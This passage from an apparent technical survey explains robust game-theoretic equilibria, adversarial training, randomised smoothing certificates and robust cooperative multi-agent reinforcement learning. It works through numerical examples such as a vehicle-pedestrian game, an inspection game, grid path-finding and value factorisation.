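| Maintain speed | 10 | 8.2 | 4 | −32 | −50 |
| Decelerate | 9 | 8.6 | 7.6 | −0.8 | −5 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### A ball around the equilibrium

Lanzetti and colleagues propose a compromise called the strategically robust equilibrium. Each agent expects the others to behave roughly as they do in equilibrium, and guards against every behaviour within a Wasserstein distance r of that. A set of strategies p is such an equilibrium if, for every agent i,

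$$p_i\in\arg\max_{\pi_i}\;\min_{\sigma:\,W(\sigma,\,p_{-i})\le r}\;u_i(\pi_i,\sigma).$$

With r = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium. Once r is large enough to include all possible behaviour, each agent plays a security strategy.

Each agent's uncertainty set is a ball centred on the other agents' strategies, p₋ᵢ, which are part of what the designer is solving for. If one agent changes its strategy, the balls of all the others move, and their best responses may change too. At an equilibrium, every agent's strategy is already a best response, so no agent has a reason to change.

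Such an equilibrium exists under the same conditions as a mixed Nash equilibrium, for instance whenever each agent has finitely many actions. Existence proofs for Nash equilibria rely on two properties of best responses, and both still hold here. First, any mixture of two best responses is also a best response, because an agent's payoff against each fixed behaviour is linear in its own probabilities, and the minimum of linear functions is concave. Second, as the other agents' strategies converge, a limit of best responses to them is a best response to the limiting strategies. This holds because the worst-case payoff is continuous, which follows from Lanzetti and colleagues' proof that a Wasserstein ball moves continuously with its centre.

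If the family always waits in equilibrium, a KL ball would not protect the vehicle against a family that crosses, just as it did not protect against rain missing from the records. A Wasserstein ball includes actions that nobody takes in equilibrium. It also includes coordinated deviations by several agents, because it is centred on their joint behaviour.

Protecting against more agents requires a larger radius. Suppose each of the other agents has one equilibrium action and departs from it independently 3% of the time. If the distance counts any change in the joint action as 1, the radius must be about 0.09 for three such agents and about 0.26 for ten.

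Duality again replaces the search through the ball with the choice of a single number, the penalty per unit of distance. Each agent chooses this number along with its strategy, which produces an ordinary game with concave payoffs. Lanzetti and colleagues use this reformulation to show that computing an approximate strategically robust equilibrium is in PPAD, the same complexity class as computing an approximate Nash equilibrium. Robustness therefore doesn't move the problem into a harder class, but computing an equilibrium may still be slow for large games. With two players, both kinds of equilibrium are solutions of a linear complementarity problem, for which solvers exist.

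For the vehicle and the family, Lanzetti and colleagues use total variation distance, which is a Wasserstein distance in which every change of action costs 1. The payoff table then gives these equilibria:

| Radius | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.022 | Maintain and wait; stop and cross; a mixed equilibrium |
| 0.022 to 0.10 | Decelerate and wait; stop and cross; a mixed equilibrium |
| 0.10 to 0.64 | Decelerate and wait |
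| Above 0.64 | Stop and wait |

The vehicle starts to slow down when the radius r is large enough that 9 − 14r exceeds 10 − 60r. Crossing in front of a stopped vehicle is no longer an equilibrium once the family's worst-case payoff from crossing, 10 − 110r, falls below the −1 it gets for waiting. Lanzetti and colleagues solved the game numerically and report slightly higher thresholds of 0.03, 0.11 and 0.66. With a radius of 0.10, the vehicle is guaranteed an average payoff of 7.6 as long as the family crosses no more than 10% of the time.

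### Whether caution can raise everyone's payoff

Protection usually lowers an agent's payoff when nothing goes wrong, as in the vehicle's drop from 10 to 9. But Lanzetti and colleagues report that robust equilibria often give every agent a higher payoff than a Nash equilibrium does, an effect they call "coordination via robustification". In one of their examples, a worker may shirk and a manager may inspect. The worker's payoff is listed first.

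| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Shirk** | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| **Work** | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

The game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which the worker shirks half the time and the manager inspects half the time. The worker's payoff is 5 and the manager's is −2.5. Fewer inspections are enough to deter a cautious worker, and a cautious manager finds inspection worthwhile at a lower rate of shirking. With a total variation radius of 0.25, both rates fall to 25%, and the payoffs rise to about 5.6 for the worker and 0.6 for the manager.

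In their other examples, whether robustness raises payoffs depends more on which Nash equilibrium it is compared with. In a free-rider game, two players each decide whether to pay 0.4 for a public good that is worth 1 to each of them, and one contribution is enough to provide it. In the Nash equilibrium where both randomise, each player gets 0.6, and a radius of 0.2 raises this to 0.64. But there are also two Nash equilibria in which only one player pays, and that player gets 0.6 while the other gets 1. Above a radius of 0.4, both players always pay and get 0.6 each, so their total is 1.2, compared with 1.6 when only one pays.

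The congestion experiment shows a similar pattern. In the version that Dörfler and colleagues present, two travellers choose between two routes, each with one stretch that has a delay of 5 per traveller and another with a fixed delay of 9. The travellers take 14 each if they split up and 19 each if they choose the same route. Adding a bridge with no delay between the routes' midpoints creates a shortcut that uses both of the stretches that can get crowded. In the worst Nash equilibrium, each traveller takes the shortcut 60% of the time and averages 18, compared with 16.5 if both chose randomly between the original routes. This is an example of Braess's paradox, in which an extra road can make everyone slower.

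With total variation distance, the shortcut becomes less attractive as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.6, there is a robust equilibrium in which nobody uses it, and the average delay is back to 16.5. However, splitting up for a delay of 14 each was a Nash equilibrium all along. Above a radius of 0.8, splitting up is no longer a robust equilibrium. Both travellers then take the two fixed stretches for a total delay of 18, because that is the only route whose delay doesn't depend on what the other traveller does.

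Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In their simulations with four firms and three markets, cautious firms produced less in case their rivals overproduced, and every firm's profit rose, whether or not the firms were identical.

A formula for two firms in one market shows when this works. If β is the fall in price per extra unit of output, a radius of r makes a firm behave as if each unit cost βr more to make. Suppose β = 1 and the price at zero output would be 12 above the true unit cost.

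| Radius | Output per firm, both cautious | Profit per firm, both cautious | One cautious firm: its profit | One cautious firm: its rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 10 | 25 |
| 6 | 2 | 16 | 0 | 36 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 36 |

At a radius of 3, the two firms earn as much as they would by colluding, and the price their customers pay rises from 4 to 6 above cost. Beyond a radius of 6, the firms produce so little that they earn less than in the Nash equilibrium. If only one firm is cautious, it loses profit to its rival at any positive radius.

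Caution can also lower everyone's payoffs. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs of 4 each for a shared stag, 2 for a hare and 0 for hunting a stag alone. With a total variation radius of r, a hunter whose partner plans to hunt the stag is guaranteed only 4(1 − r) for hunting it too. Above a radius of 0.5, both therefore hunt hares and get 2 each instead of 4.

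So the effect of caution depends on what the agents guard against. It helps when it discourages behavior that harms the others, such as overproduction or shirking, but hurts when a good outcome requires the agents to rely on each other.

### Risk-averse quantal response equilibria

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, replace the hard edge of the ball with a gradual penalty. The adversary may choose any behaviour for the other agents, but pays more the further it moves from their equilibrium strategies. With a KL penalty, agent i values a strategy at

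$$v_i(\pi_i)=\min_{\sigma}\Big\{u_i(\pi_i,\sigma)+\frac{1}{\tau_i}D(\sigma\,\|\,\pi_{-i})\Big\},$$

where a larger τᵢ means more risk aversion. The agents are also boundedly rational. They choose better actions more often but never settle on one with certainty, a pattern called a quantal response. In the mathematics, this comes from subtracting κᵢνᵢ(πᵢ), where νᵢ penalises concentrated strategies and κᵢ sets how random the agent is. When every agent's strategy is optimal by this measure, the result is a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium.

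The two ingredients work together in the vehicle's game. If the family waits with certainty, the KL penalty for crossing is infinite, so risk aversion has no effect. If the family crosses by mistake 1% of the time, a vehicle with τ = 0.1 values maintaining its speed at −6.1 and decelerating at 8.7, so it decelerates. A risk-neutral vehicle would value them at 9.4 and 8.9 and maintain its speed.

Mazumdar and colleagues introduced the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium mainly to make equilibria easier to compute. They give each player its own adversary, which turns a two-player game into a four-player one. Each adversary gains whatever its player loses through the game's payoffs, so those payoffs cancel out. Only the penalties connect the two original players, and enough randomness in their strategies offsets the penalties' effect. If all four players then use simple learning rules that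 do almost as well as their best fixed strategies, their play leads on average to a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium of the original game.

The condition for this involves the players' risk aversion and randomness but not the game's payoffs. With KL penalties and a logarithmic form of νᵢ, it is

$$\kappa_1\kappa_2\tau_1\tau_2\ge 1.$$

This is consistent with the hardness of computing Nash equilibria, because as the players become perfectly rational and risk-neutral, all four numbers approach zero and the condition fails.

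Mazumdar and colleagues support the model with laboratory data from 13 two-player games. In each game, some parameter values that satisfy the condition reproduce people's average play to within 1%. This is weak evidence about how people think, because the model has four adjustable parameters and only two averages to match in each game.

Later work extends the method to longer interactions. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) gives a learning algorithm that provably converges in two-player games that have no final step, and *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) does the same with a method that learns a policy and its value together. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) applies the idea to agents that must work with unfamiliar teammates.

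Gonzales and colleagues extend it to large state spaces, assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. Over K episodes of H steps, their regret bound grows with √(Kd³H³), plus a term proportional to K for errors in estimating risks and solving each step's game. The average regret therefore approaches zero only if those errors do too. As in Zheng and Lin's work, d can still grow exponentially with the number of agents.

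With enough regularisation, small errors in the estimated payoffs provably cause only small changes in the equilibrium. Nash equilibria lack this property. Suppose two players each get 1 for matching on action A, α for matching on B, and nothing otherwise. A rule that always selects the better equilibrium switches both players from A to B as α rises past 1, so a tiny estimation error can reverse the policy.

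Gonzales and colleagues had agents play a stag hunt on a 9 × 9 grid. The least cautious agents learned to hunt stags and earned a team return near 60, while the most cautious settled on hares and earned about 20. When partners began to act erratically, the cautious agents kept a larger share of their original return. But that share makes them look better than they were, since keeping 40% of a return of 60 still leaves more than keeping all of 20.

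Caution was more useful in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. With their training partners, moderately cautious agents did about as well as the others. When the partner made a fixed, unhelpful move 30% of the time, the moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their return, while less cautious agents and those trained with Nash equilibria kept less than 40%.

### Minimax policy gradients

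In 2019, Li and other researchers published an earlier method, M3DDPG, which applied worst-case reasoning about other agents to neural networks. During training, each agent has a network that estimates its return from everyone's actions. The agent improves its policy assuming that the others will change their actions slightly in ways that reduce this estimate.

Finding the worst such actions is generally intractable, so M3DDPG moves the others' actions one gradient step in the direction that lowers the estimate fastest. *ROMAX* (2021) points out that this may find only a local worst case. For example, if an agent's return falls slightly when a neighbour moves left but collapses when the neighbour moves far to the right, a small step to the left misses the collapse. The value found this way therefore can't serve as a certificate.

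Assuming that other agents are hostile also suits competitive tasks better than cooperative ones. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) found the method useful in highly competitive games but too pessimistic when agents had to cooperate. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) likewise describes its improvements as limited to adversarial tasks.

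### When an opponent leaves the set

A security strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the other agents do. Playing a Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees the equilibrium payoff only if the others play their part of the same equilibrium. In the equilibrium where the vehicle maintains its speed and the family waits, the vehicle gets 10, but it gets −50 if the family steps into the road.

A strategically robust equilibrium guarantees a payoff only against behavior inside the ball. The vehicle that allowed for a 10% chance of crossing is guaranteed at least 7.6 within that limit. If the family crosses 70% of the time, decelerating gives −0.8, which is worse than stopping. The loss still grows in proportion to the deviation, by 0.14 for each extra percentage point, compared with 0.6 for a vehicle that maintains its speed.

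The penalty in a risk-averse equilibrium leads to a guarantee with no sharp edge. It follows from the definition of vᵢ that, for any behaviour σ of the others,

$$u_i(\pi_i,\sigma)\;\ge\;v_i(\pi_i)-\frac{1}{\tau_i}D(\sigma\,\|\,\pi_{-i}).$$

The vehicle with τ = 0.1 expects the family to cross 1% of the time. If the family crosses 10% of the time instead, the formula guarantees about 7.3 for decelerating, close to the true 7.6. At 70%, it guarantees only −17.5, which is uninformative because decelerating can never give less than −5. The guarantee is therefore useful only near the equilibrium. M3DDPG has no proven lower bound at any distance from the equilibrium.

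An opponent may also have a good reason to leave the set. In the inspection game with a radius of 0.25, the manager inspects 25% of the time and is guaranteed an average of −2.5 as long as the worker shirks no more than half the time. But a worker who notices how rare inspections are can shirk every time and earn 7.5 instead of 5.6, which lowers the manager's average to −8.75. In the ordinary Nash equilibrium, the worker gains nothing by shirking more. The cautious equilibrium makes both players better off only while the worker stays cautious.

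## Adversarial training and the limits of its certificates

For deep neural networks, developers usually look for the worst case by trial. Adversarial training alternates between two steps:

1. Search: an attacker takes the current model and a training example, and looks for a small change to the example that raises the model's loss.
2. Repair: the developer adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the changed example.

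The retrained model has different weak points, so the search starts again. The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method. It calculates whether increasing each number in the input would raise or lower the loss, then changes every number by the same small amount in the direction that raises it. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and, after each one, moves the input back within the permitted distance of the original if it has left that range.

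If θ stands for the model's weights and the attacker may move each example z by at most ε, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|u\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta,z+u)\Big].$$

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes adversarial training as DRO with a Wasserstein ball that limits the largest distance any example moves instead of the average distance. Limiting only the average gives the attacker more freedom. Suppose a model misclassifies one image after a change of size 1 and another after a change of size 3. An attacker limited to 2 per image can fool the model only on the first, but one limited to an average of 2 can fool it on both.

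### One search for each data point

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, start from the average limit and use its dual form, in which each example has its own search. They fix the penalty γ in advance instead of the radius, and train the model on

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\varphi_\gamma(\theta,z)\big],\qquad \varphi_\gamma(\theta,z)=\max_{z'}\big\{\ell(\theta,z')-\gamma\,c(z,z')\big\},$$

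where c(z, z′) is the cost of changing z into z′. The procedure is the same as in adversarial training. The program draws an example, changes it step by step to increase the expression in braces, and updates the weights on the result. The only difference is that a penalty restrains the change instead of a fixed limit.

Gradient steps may stop at a low peak and miss a higher one. Sinha and colleagues rule this out with a condition on how quickly the loss's slope changes. Their cost grows with the square of the distance, so subtracting it bends the loss downwards. Suppose the cost is half the squared distance. If the slope of the loss never changes by more than L per unit of distance, and γ is greater than L, the expression in braces has a single peak, and gradient steps reach it quickly.

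For example, suppose a delivery arrives 3 minutes late and the loss is the square of the delay, which has a curvature of 2 everywhere. With γ = 4, the attacker chooses a delay of z′ minutes to maximize z′² − 2(z′ − 3)², which has a single peak of 18 at z′ = 6. With γ = 2, the attacker maximizes 6z′ − 9, which increases without limit as z′ grows.

The certificate follows from the same formula. With high probability over the draw of n training examples, for every radius r,

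$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,z)]\;\le\;\gamma r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi_\gamma(\theta,z_i)+\text{sampling error}.$$

W_c is the Wasserstein distance with cost c. P is the distribution that produced the examples, so r can cover a real shift and doesn't have to shrink as the data grow.

If the late delivery is the only case, there is no sampling error and the bound at radius r is 4r + 18. Changing the delay from 3 to 6 minutes uses a radius of 4.5, where the bound is 36, exactly the loss from a six-minute delay. At a radius of 0.5, the bound is 20 but the true worst case is 16. The certificate is therefore valid at every radius and exact at the radius the attacker's change uses. The designer chooses γ and learns this radius afterwards.

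### Why the certificate lapses in deep networks

The inequality holds for any γ and any network, but the calculated bound is reliable only if each search finds the global maximum.

Most deep networks break the curvature condition because they use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Its slope jumps at zero, so no finite L exists. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst change to an input is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and they recommend smooth alternatives.

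A smooth network can still have very high curvature, and γ must then be high too. In the delivery example, raising γ from 4 to 10 moves the peak from 6 minutes to 3.75 and reduces the radius at which the bound is exact from 4.5 to about 0.28. A designer who wants protection against larger changes has to lower γ, eventually below L, where the search may fail.

Sinha and his co-authors trained a smooth network to recognise handwritten digits. At their chosen penalty γ, the search for the worst-case change to an image had a single maximum for 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, gradient steps were not guaranteed to find the maximum. They describe their method as a heuristic like any other when γ is small. It matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against changes too small to see, but did worse against large ones.

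The sampling error, which grows with the complexity of the model, is another obstacle. Sinha and his co-authors concede that the full bound may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave the sampling error out when they compare their certificate with measured losses. A designer can avoid this error by applying the formula to a fixed set of test examples, but the certificate then covers only changes to those examples.

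### What an attack can prove

A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a better attack might succeed. Bai and colleagues note that each attack gives an upper bound on a model's worst-case accuracy, while certification gives a lower bound. If the best known attack leaves a model with 60% accuracy and a proof guarantees 40%, its worst-case accuracy is between 40% and 60%. More adversarial training may raise the accuracy under attack without changing the guaranteed accuracy.

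They also give a quick estimate of the worst-case loss for small radii, which is the ordinary loss plus the radius times a typical size of the loss's gradient. The error becomes negligible relative to the radius as the radius approaches zero. This estimate is not a certificate, because the theorem doesn't bound the error at any particular radius.

Randomised smoothing does give an upper bound on the damage, even for networks too complex to analyse. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the standard version in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, uses it to measure how stable a robot's actions are. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the noisy copies leads to the same action, no change to the input smaller than

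$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed choice. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.1, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.13 and a share of 99% gives 0.23.

This works because changing the input shifts all the noisy copies together. If the change is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions of copies overlap heavily, so no network can give very different answers on them. A change of size δ lowers the share from p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), which stays above one half until δ reaches R. The proof needs no assumption about curvature and covers attacks that nobody has thought of.

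The certificate applies to the smoothed policy, not the original network. The guarantee is also probabilistic, because p has to be estimated from samples. Ahmed uses 500 copies and allows a 0.1% chance of error for each certificate. Even if all 500 copies led to the same action, the certified radius would be at most about 0.22. More noise can increase the radius, but the network then has to act on less accurate inputs.

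### The adversary as a second player

The attacks described so far are computed from scratch for each input. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) made the adversary a learning agent. The adversary applies forces to a simulated robot, and its reward is the negative of the robot controller's reward. The controller trains for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trains against the fixed controller, and so on. A learned adversary can plan ahead, for example by giving a walking robot a small push that leaves it badly placed for the next one.

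Adversarial training is a zero-sum game between the controller and the adversary, but gradient training may not reach its equilibrium. Suppose the controller chooses a number x, the adversary chooses y, and the controller's loss is xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% a round. If they take turns, they circle the equilibrium without settling. The average of their choices can approach the equilibrium, but developers normally use the last network rather than an average over training.

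The theorem of Sinha and colleagues covers a more favourable case, in which γ is greater than the curvature. The average squared gradient of the penalised objective then falls in proportion to 1/√T over T training steps, down to a floor set by the accuracy of the inner search. Training therefore approaches a stationary point, where no small change to the weights gives a first-order improvement, though a very different set of weights may still be much better. The theorem doesn't cover two deep networks that train against each other over many time steps.

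Progress during training is also hard to interpret. If an adversary stops finding weaknesses, the controller may have become robust, or the adversary may be stuck. Testing the finished controller against a newly trained adversary can reveal that the first one was stuck. Go programs, for example, still lost to new attackers after several rounds of adversarial training. But if the new adversary also fails, that still does not certify that the controller is robust.

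Developers often change the procedure to keep training stable. When Ahmed computed attacks from the policy being trained, the policy soon became almost deterministic and stopped exploring. Computing attacks from a frozen copy of an earlier policy avoided this, but those attacks target the earlier policy's weaknesses.

Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning*, instead increased the disturbance gradually during training. Three agents had to occupy three landmarks while random noise distorted what they observed. Agents trained at a fixed noise level succeeded in all test episodes at a level of 0.5, but in only 60% at 0.55. With gradual increases, they succeeded in 94% at 1.1. Agents trained with noise in both observations and actions succeeded in 93% of episodes with observation noise of 1 and 96% with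 action noise of 3, but in 26% with both. The noise was random, so a deliberate attacker might do more damage at the same level.

### When attackers control what the agents see

In the robust games described earlier, every agent knows the true state and is uncertain only about rewards or dynamics. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) studies teams of agents that share the same reward and whose observations are under attack. Each agent has its own attacker, which knows the true state and can show the agent any state from a permitted set. The agents act on what they see, but rewards and transitions depend on the true state.

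For any fixed team policy, the attackers have a best response, because finding it is an ordinary decision problem with the team's losses as rewards. The difficulty is in choosing the team's policy. Han and colleagues show this with an example that has two agents and two states. Each agent chooses left or right. In state one they earn 1 for choosing the same side, and in state two they earn 1 for choosing different sides. Choosing the same side always switches the state, and choosing different sides leaves it unchanged. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100. The attackers can make either state look like the other.

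| Policy | Worst-case value from state one | Worst-case value from state two |
|---|---|---|
| Same side if it looks like state one, different sides if it looks like state two | 0 | 0 |
| Always different sides | 0 | 100 |
| Always the same side | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Each robot flips a coin | 50 | 50 |

The first policy earns 100 from both states without an attack, but the attackers can reduce this to 0 by swapping the two states' appearances. Under this attack, no policy is best from both starting states. To guarantee 100 from state two, the robots must choose different sides whatever they see. They then also choose different sides in state one, where they earn nothing instead of the 50 they would have earned by flipping coins.

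A designer who knows that the agents see the true state can solve each state separately, because the choice in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another. Here the robots may see the same thing in both states, and if they do, they must act the same way in both. This links the states through the robots' policy, even if the attackers can choose freely in each state.

Han and colleagues therefore propose a weaker goal, the robust agent policy. It maximises the worst-case value averaged over the starting states:

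$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{s_0}\Pr(s_0)\,\min_{\chi}V_{\pi,\chi}(s_0),$$

where χ is the attackers' joint policy. They prove that such a policy exists whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite. Since the agents share a reward, no agent can raise this worst-case average by changing its own policy alone.

The optimal policy depends on where episodes start. If the robots always start in state two, choosing different sides every time is optimal and guarantees a reward of 100. If they later start in state one, the same policy earns 0. So a policy that protects against false observations can still fail when the starting state changes.

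Han and colleagues look for such policies by training policy and attacker networks together with gradient steps. In the landmark task, where higher scores are better, their agents averaged −401 under trained attackers, while three earlier methods averaged −516 to −572. Without attacks, those three averaged −382 to −391. The −401 is not a guaranteed minimum, because the attackers came from the training of Han and colleagues' own agents and nobody trained new ones against the finished policies.

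### Whether a robust Nash equilibrium exists

Han and colleagues also argue that a robust Nash equilibrium may not exist. Their definition requires that no player, whether agent or attacker, can gain by deviating alone, whatever the starting state. Their second game has the same rewards, but choosing the same side now always leads to state one, and choosing different sides always leads to state two. The robots do best by always choosing the same side if they start in state one, and by always choosing different sides if they start in state two. Han and colleagues conclude that these requirements conflict and that the game has no equilibrium.

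The argument does not account for equilibria that are bad for the team. If both robots flip coins regardless of what they observe, neither can change the 50% chance of a match by acting alone, and false observations don't affect it. Flipping coins is therefore an equilibrium from both states, although its value is only 50.

A version with one robot supports their conclusion. Suppose the robot earns 1 each time it goes left in state one or right in state two, and going left always leads to state one and going right to state two. Always going left guarantees 100 from state one, and always going right guarantees 100 from state two. An equilibrium policy would have to guarantee 100 from both states, since otherwise the robot could gain by switching to one of these policies. To do that, it would have to go left in state one and right in state two, which is impossible when the attacker makes the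 states look identical.

He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, state that an equilibrium does exist under five conditions:

- The sets of states, actions and attacker actions are finite.
- Rewards are bounded.
- Rewards and transition probabilities do not change over time.
- In each true state, every attacker action displays a different state, and the attacker can display every state.
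- All agents share one reward function.

The shared reward lets He and colleagues treat the problem as a zero-sum game between the team and its attackers. They acknowledge that their five conditions don't always hold in practice. However, the one-robot game appears to meet all five, so the theorem seems to need a further restriction if one policy must be in equilibrium from every starting state. This conflict doesn't arise when each state is considered separately. Han and colleagues prove that every finite game of the kind they study has an equilibrium for any one state.

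If the attackers must always relabel the states in the same one-to-one way, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov game. The robots can learn that "one" means "two", because what they see still identifies the true state. They lose this advantage if the attackers choose the labels after seeing the team's policy.

### Path-finding with adversarial training and smoothing

Ahmed tested adversarial training and smoothing together on a team of four agents. The agents had 64 steps to reach separate goals on an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles. Each agent saw only a 5 × 5 window, encoded as 75 zeros and ones that showed obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal. All four used the same network. At every step, an attacker could change each of the 75 numbers by up to a set amount, but could not alter the grid itself.

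Ahmed trained an ordinary policy, then started adversarial training from it. About 30% of the inputs in this second stage contained attacks computed from a frozen copy of the ordinary policy. One penalty discouraged the policy from changing its action probabilities when a five-step search altered the observation, and another did the same for random changes. Ahmed kept the version that performed best under attack rather than the one with the highest ordinary reward.

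A further round of training added a term that rewards a larger smoothing radius. For comparison, Ahmed also trained a separate network for smoothness afterwards, using situations recorded from the adversarially trained policy. The tests covered 21 attack and noise settings, each with 30 episodes and a total of 120 attempts to reach a goal.

| Training | Goals reached without attack | Average over 21 settings | Worst setting | Average certified radius |
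|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adversarial | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adversarial, with smoothness term | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Adversarial, then separate smoothness training | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

Adversarial training greatly improved the worst result, and without attacks it did almost as well as ordinary training, with a difference of one goal in 120. The smoothness term added another 18 percentage points in the worst setting. That gain is based on the average of three runs of the final round, which scored 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. All three runs started from the same adversarially trained policy, so their spread doesn't measure how much results would vary if the whole procedure were repeated.

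The policy with the largest certified radius had the worst results. Ahmed attributes this to the separately trained network encountering situations missing from its training data. The certificate couldn't detect this problem because it measures only whether an action stays the same, not whether it is good. An agent that always waits would have the largest radius the test can certify, but it would never reach its goal.

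The true worst cases may also be worse than the measured ones. Ahmed attributes the ordinary policy's 2.5% to a single step of the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.20. Projected gradient descent is normally the stronger attack, but at the same budget, ten steps from five random starting points left the policy with 72.5%. If both figures are correct, projected gradient descent missed most of the damage, and it may have missed weaknesses in the defended policies too. Both attacks are designed to change individual agents' actions, and the changes that do this best don't necessarily cause the worst traffic jams. Ahmed doesn't claim that the tests found the true worst case.

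### From one agent's certificate to the team's

Ahmed gives no certificate for the team, but the certificates for individual actions could in principle be combined into one. If every agent's observation stays within its certified radius at the first step, the attack changes none of the four smoothed actions, and the team reaches the same next state as it would have without the attack. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so if the condition holds at every step, the attack has no effect on the episode.

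This requires every radius along the way to be large enough, so a large average radius would not be sufficient. The average in the table is also small compared with the attacks. Smoothing measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 75 numbers. Changing each number by 0.20 therefore gives a size of 1.73, about 12 times the average radius of 0.141. If all 75 numbers change by the same amount, a radius of 0.141 covers the change only when that amount is less than about 0.016.

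The chances of error also add up. Four agents make up to 256 decisions over 64 steps. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25.6%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require an error chance of about 0.004% per certificate, which takes more noisy copies to achieve the same radius.

If one agent's observation moves outside its certified radius, the agent may change its action and block a neighbour. The other agents' certificates don't limit the resulting delay, because they cover false observations and not real changes in other agents' positions.

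A complete team certificate would also apply only to the smoothed policy, whose existing certificates cover individual actions. Ahmed found that smoothing the actions reduced success without attacks to about 65%, so the unsmoothed network was the better one to use. That network scored 77.5% in its worst test setting but has no certificate.

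## Teams with a shared goal

Agents that share one reward have no conflict of interest, so the designer can look for the policy that is best for the whole team. Coordination is still difficult because each agent sees only part of the situation and often cannot communicate. A warehouse robot, for instance, has to choose its next move from its own sensor readings, without knowing what the other robots have seen.

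Developers often address this with centralised training with decentralised execution. The learning program can use every agent's observations and actions during training, but each agent chooses its actions using only its own history during execution.

### Dividing the team's value among its members

Let Q_tot(**h**, **a**) be the team's expected return if the agents have histories **h**, take the joint action **a**, and act as well as possible afterwards. The team wants the joint action with the highest Q_tot, but a large team has too many joint actions to compare. Value factorisation gives each agent i a value function Qᵢ that depends only on its own history hᵢ and action aᵢ, so each agent compares only its own actions. For this to work, the agents' separate choices must together form a joint action that is best for the team:

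$$\Big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(h_1,a_1),\;\dots,\;\arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big)\in\arg\max_{\mathbf a}Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a).$$

Several methods meet this condition. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add up the individual values to get the team's value. QMIX combines them more flexibly, but requires that the team's value never fall when one agent's value rises. QTRAN learns a separate function for the team's value and trains the individual values to agree with it at the best joint action.

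### When each agent guards against its own worst case

Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) show in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* that if each agent is made robust separately in an uncertain environment, the agents' choices may no longer match the team's. In their example, two agents each choose action 1 or 2, the true environment is either I or II, and the team's value is the sum of the agents' values.

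| | Environment I | Environment II | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes action 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Agent 1 takes action 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2 takes action 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2 takes action 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Team: both take action 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Team: agent 1 takes 1, agent 2 takes 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Team: agent 1 takes 2, agent 2 takes 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
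| Team: both take action 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When each agent judges actions by its own worst case, agent 1 picks action 2 and agent 2 picks action 1. This guarantees the team 0.6, but taking the same action would have guaranteed 0.7. The agents undervalue that option because their worst cases occur in different environments. When both take action 1, their separate worst cases add up to 0.5, but the team gets 0.7 because both agents are always in the same environment.

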